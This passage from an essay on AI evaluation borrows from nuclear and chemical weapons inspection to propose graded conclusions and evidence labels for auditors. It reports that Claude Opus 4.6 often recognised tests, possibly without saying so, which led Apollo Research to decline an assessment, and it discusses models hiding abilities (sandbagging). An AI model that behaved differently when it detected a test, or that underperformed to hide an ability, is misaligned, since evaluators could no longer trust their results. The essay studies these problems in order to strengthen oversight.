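If the model failed the weaker test twice and the failures were independent, the 15% would fall to about 6%. But if it failed the first time because the prompts were poor, it will probably fail again for the same reason, so changing the elicitation method usually helps more than repeating the test.

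These detection rates are hard to estimate, even with models trained to hide an ability, and few evaluators publish them. Even a rough range is useful, because a reader who learns that the test would catch between half and four-fifths of capable models can tell that a negative result is only weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

### How inspectors word their conclusions

The IAEA issues graded conclusions every year. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (IAEA, 2020) shows how the grade depends on what inspectors could examine as well as what they found.

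| States in 2019 | What the agency found | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 69 with a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol | No sign of diversion, and no sign of undeclared material or activities | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| 62 with both | No sign of diversion; evaluation of undeclared activities still under way | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
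| 44 with the agreement only | No sign of diversion | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| 10 treaty members without an agreement | Nothing to report | No conclusion |

The agency also "could not draw any conclusion" about North Korea, where it carried out no safeguards work. It was unable to give one other state the top grade for 2019, although that state had received it before. A state can therefore lose the top grade without being caught cheating.

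AI evaluators should copy the distinction between "declared material" and "all material". A finding about the model the developer supplied corresponds to a conclusion about declared material only, and the evaluators' report should say so.

All these conclusions begin with "no indication", and their strength depends on how hard the agency looked. For example, the agency had no indication of Iraq's secret programme before 1991.

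OPCW investigators reach a different kind of conclusion. They decide whether there are "reasonable grounds" to believe that somebody carried out a particular attack. In January 2023 they found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in April 2018, killing 43 identified people. Syria had refused to deal with the team, which relied on other evidence and tested rival explanations, including the claim that somebody had staged the scene.

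The "reasonable grounds" standard lets investigators reach a finding without the suspect's cooperation, but nobody has attached a number to it. One reader may take it to mean just over 50% likely, and another nearly certain.

An AI evaluator has several options, and she needs more than "safe" and "dangerous".

| Conclusion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The model has the ability | One well-documented success |
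| The model probably lacks the ability, on stated assumptions | A test likely to detect it, and a score well short of the threshold |
| Nothing alarming appeared in what the evaluator examined | A clear account of what she examined |
| The evidence supports no conclusion | An explanation of what went wrong or was missing |
| No assessment | A decision that the available work would mislead readers |

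Financial auditors have a similar range of conclusions. If they can't get enough evidence, and what is missing could matter throughout the accounts, they issue a "disclaimer of opinion". Investors and banks know this is bad news, but AI evaluation has no equivalent that readers recognise.

### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research used the last of these options in February 2026. In *A Science of Scheming*, its published list of assessments, Apollo wrote of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, "We declined to provide any formal assessment". The list doesn't include a reason.

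The explanation appeared in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system card*, released with the model. Apollo had seen no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model often said it was being tested. Apollo thought it would learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken significant time.

Apollo's decision makes sense given the arithmetic above. Suppose a model recognises the test and behaves well whether or not it would misbehave elsewhere. An evaluator who thought there was a 30% chance that it would misbehave elsewhere would still think so after the test. Publishing the clean results as an assessment would have encouraged readers to treat them as reassuring.

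The model's comments about being tested were also an unreliable guide to whether it recognized a test. Anthropic's measure of how often the model said it recognized one had improved since the previous model. But according to the system card, in a passage quoted by *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, other analysis suggested the model could often tell tests from real use without saying so.

An evaluator who can't measure misbehaviour because the model recognises her tests may still be able to measure how often it recognises them, and readers can use that result. In May 2026 Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of test recognition it had observed, and listed that as its key finding.

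Anthropic released Opus 4.6 anyway. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical analysis on the forum LessWrong, objects that the system card treats Apollo's failure to get meaningful results as a minor procedural detail. It also notes that Anthropic's judgement about the model's autonomy rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff and on qualitative impressions, because the formal tests had become too easy for the model. On one task, the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up against a threshold of 100-fold.

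Anthropic had other evidence. METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) lists the company's claims, including that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. That assessment drew on studies of the model's internals and monitoring of real use, which are harder for a model to game than a staged test. Anthropic may well have been right about the model, but Apollo's decision removed one source of independent evidence, and the critic is right that a reader could easily miss this.

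### A form for AI findings

Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to follow a standard structure that covers scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. They also want each finding to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. This is a good outline for a whole report. Within it, readers also need to know how well the evaluator checked each claim, and four labels are enough for that:

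- **Observed:** the evaluator saw it herself, in her own test or in a raw record.
- **Independently corroborated:** a source outside the developer's control supports it.
- **Written assurance:** the developer has formally stated it, and nobody has checked.
- **Unchecked:** the conclusion depends on it, and the evaluator has no evidence either way.

Here is how an evaluator might fill in the form to support the finding that an invented model probably can't help a novice make a dangerous virus.

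| Claim | Status | Requested and refused | What would have changed the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model scored 31% on laboratory problems, against 58% for experts | Observed | Permission to train the model further | A score above 50% with any method |
| Customers get the model she tested | Independently corroborated, by comparing answers from a customer account the developer didn't know about | The file's hash | A clear difference in the answers on biology |
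| Nobody trained the model to underperform | Written assurance | The training code, as a trade secret | A reward for low scores |
| The company has no model that is better at biology | Unchecked | A list of internal models | Any model with a higher score |

The last row rules out a finding about the company but doesn't affect one about the product. The third row affects both findings. If the evaluator is 95% sure of the first claim, 90% sure of the second and 80% sure of the third, and her doubts are independent, she can be only about 68% sure that all three are true.

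The last column protects the developer as well as the reader. UNMOVIC ended each of its 29 entries with a list of things Iraq could do to resolve the issue, partly so that nobody could keep demanding more evidence once Iraq had complied. An evaluator should fill in this column before the tests, and should check that an honest developer could produce what she asks for. If she asks for records that nobody kept, honest developers will fail along with dishonest ones.

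Some of the evidence will remain private. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research distinguishes reports whose conclusions follow from facts readers can see from reports that amount to "based on private facts, things look ok". The second kind may be unavoidable when the facts are trade secrets, but the evaluator can at least mark which claims rest on evidence readers haven't seen.

### Whether refusal should count against a developer

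If a developer refuses to show an evaluator its training code, one view is that the evaluator should assume the worst, because otherwise developers benefit from secrecy. According to Shlegeris, if evaluators make their best guess about whatever they can't see, a company with surprisingly bad results is better off hiding them. But if they give low marks for poor access, readers can't take the marks at face value, and the company can tell its staff that the evaluator has no idea what is going on. The rating project AI Lab Watch ran into this problem when it gave Google a poor score for security because Google had disclosed little. Some employees of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, thought the project less credible as a result.

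Developers reply that they also have security and trade-secret reasons to refuse to share evidence. These reasons are real, and they make refusal weaker evidence of guilt, just as missing records are weaker evidence of guilt because carelessness could explain them.

In another illustrative case, an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer's code contains something damaging. A developer with something to hide would refuse to show her the code 80% of the time, and one with only trade secrets to protect would refuse 50% of the time, so a refusal raises her estimate to about 41%. Suppose she instead offers to read only the parts that set the model's rewards, on the company's premises and without taking notes. If a developer with only trade secrets to protect would refuse that offer just 10% of the time, and one with something to hide would still refuse 80% of the time, a refusal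 raises her estimate from 30% to about 77%.

An evaluator should offer the least intrusive access that would answer her question before drawing strong conclusions from a refusal. A developer that turns down such an offer should explain why and propose another way to answer the question. Chemical weapons inspectors can expect the same from a state under managed access.

The evaluator also shouldn't inflate her estimate of the danger to punish the developer for refusing to provide evidence. She can report her honest estimate alongside the refusal, and whoever acts on the report can penalize the refusal. This keeps the estimate credible and still discourages secrecy, but it works only if someone imposes the penalty.

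### Who acts on non-cooperation

The IAEA's board can act without proof that a state has diverted nuclear material. Under the standard safeguards agreement, it can report a state to the Security Council if it finds that the agency is "not able to verify" that none was diverted. The board may also cut off the agency's technical assistance, and the agency's members may suspend a persistent violator's privileges. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have similar powers, and in April 2021 they suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the OPCW. Sanctions and force are matters for the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto them.

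This separates the inspectors, who report, from the governments, which decide. That separation broke down over Iraq. Under a draft resolution of 7 March 2003, which the Iraq Inquiry reproduces, Iraq would have failed to take its final opportunity unless the Security Council concluded by 17 March that Iraq was cooperating fully. Clearing Iraq would therefore have required a council decision, which the United States or Britain, both backers of the draft, could have vetoed. The draft never came to a vote, and both countries invaded without it.

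A default of failure can be reasonable. Airlines, for example, bear the burden of showing that an aircraft is fit to fly. But the default is fair only if the inspected party can meet the test in the time allowed and the judge hasn't already made up its mind. Iraq had ten days to satisfy the UN Security Council, and two of the council's permanent members were preparing to attack it.

AI has no such council. An evaluator who meets a refusal can withhold her conclusion, withdraw, or, if her contract allows, report the refusal. The developer can still release the model, as Anthropic did after Apollo's decision. The European Commission can fine a company that refuses it access, but this power doesn't cover a refusal to a private evaluator.

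Brundage and colleagues suggest other ways to discourage refusal. Governments could require audits before they buy AI systems, with stricter requirements for defence and health. Insurers could consider audits when deciding whether to cover AI risks, once regulators have settled which risks insurers may exclude. A supervisory body modelled on the one that oversees American company auditors could withdraw accreditation from lenient evaluators, which would make it harder for a developer to replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one.

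A developer and an evaluator could also agree on the consequences of a refusal before the work begins. For example, they could write into the contract that if a refusal prevents the evaluator from reaching a conclusion, the developer must either delay the release or have its board explain publicly why it went ahead.
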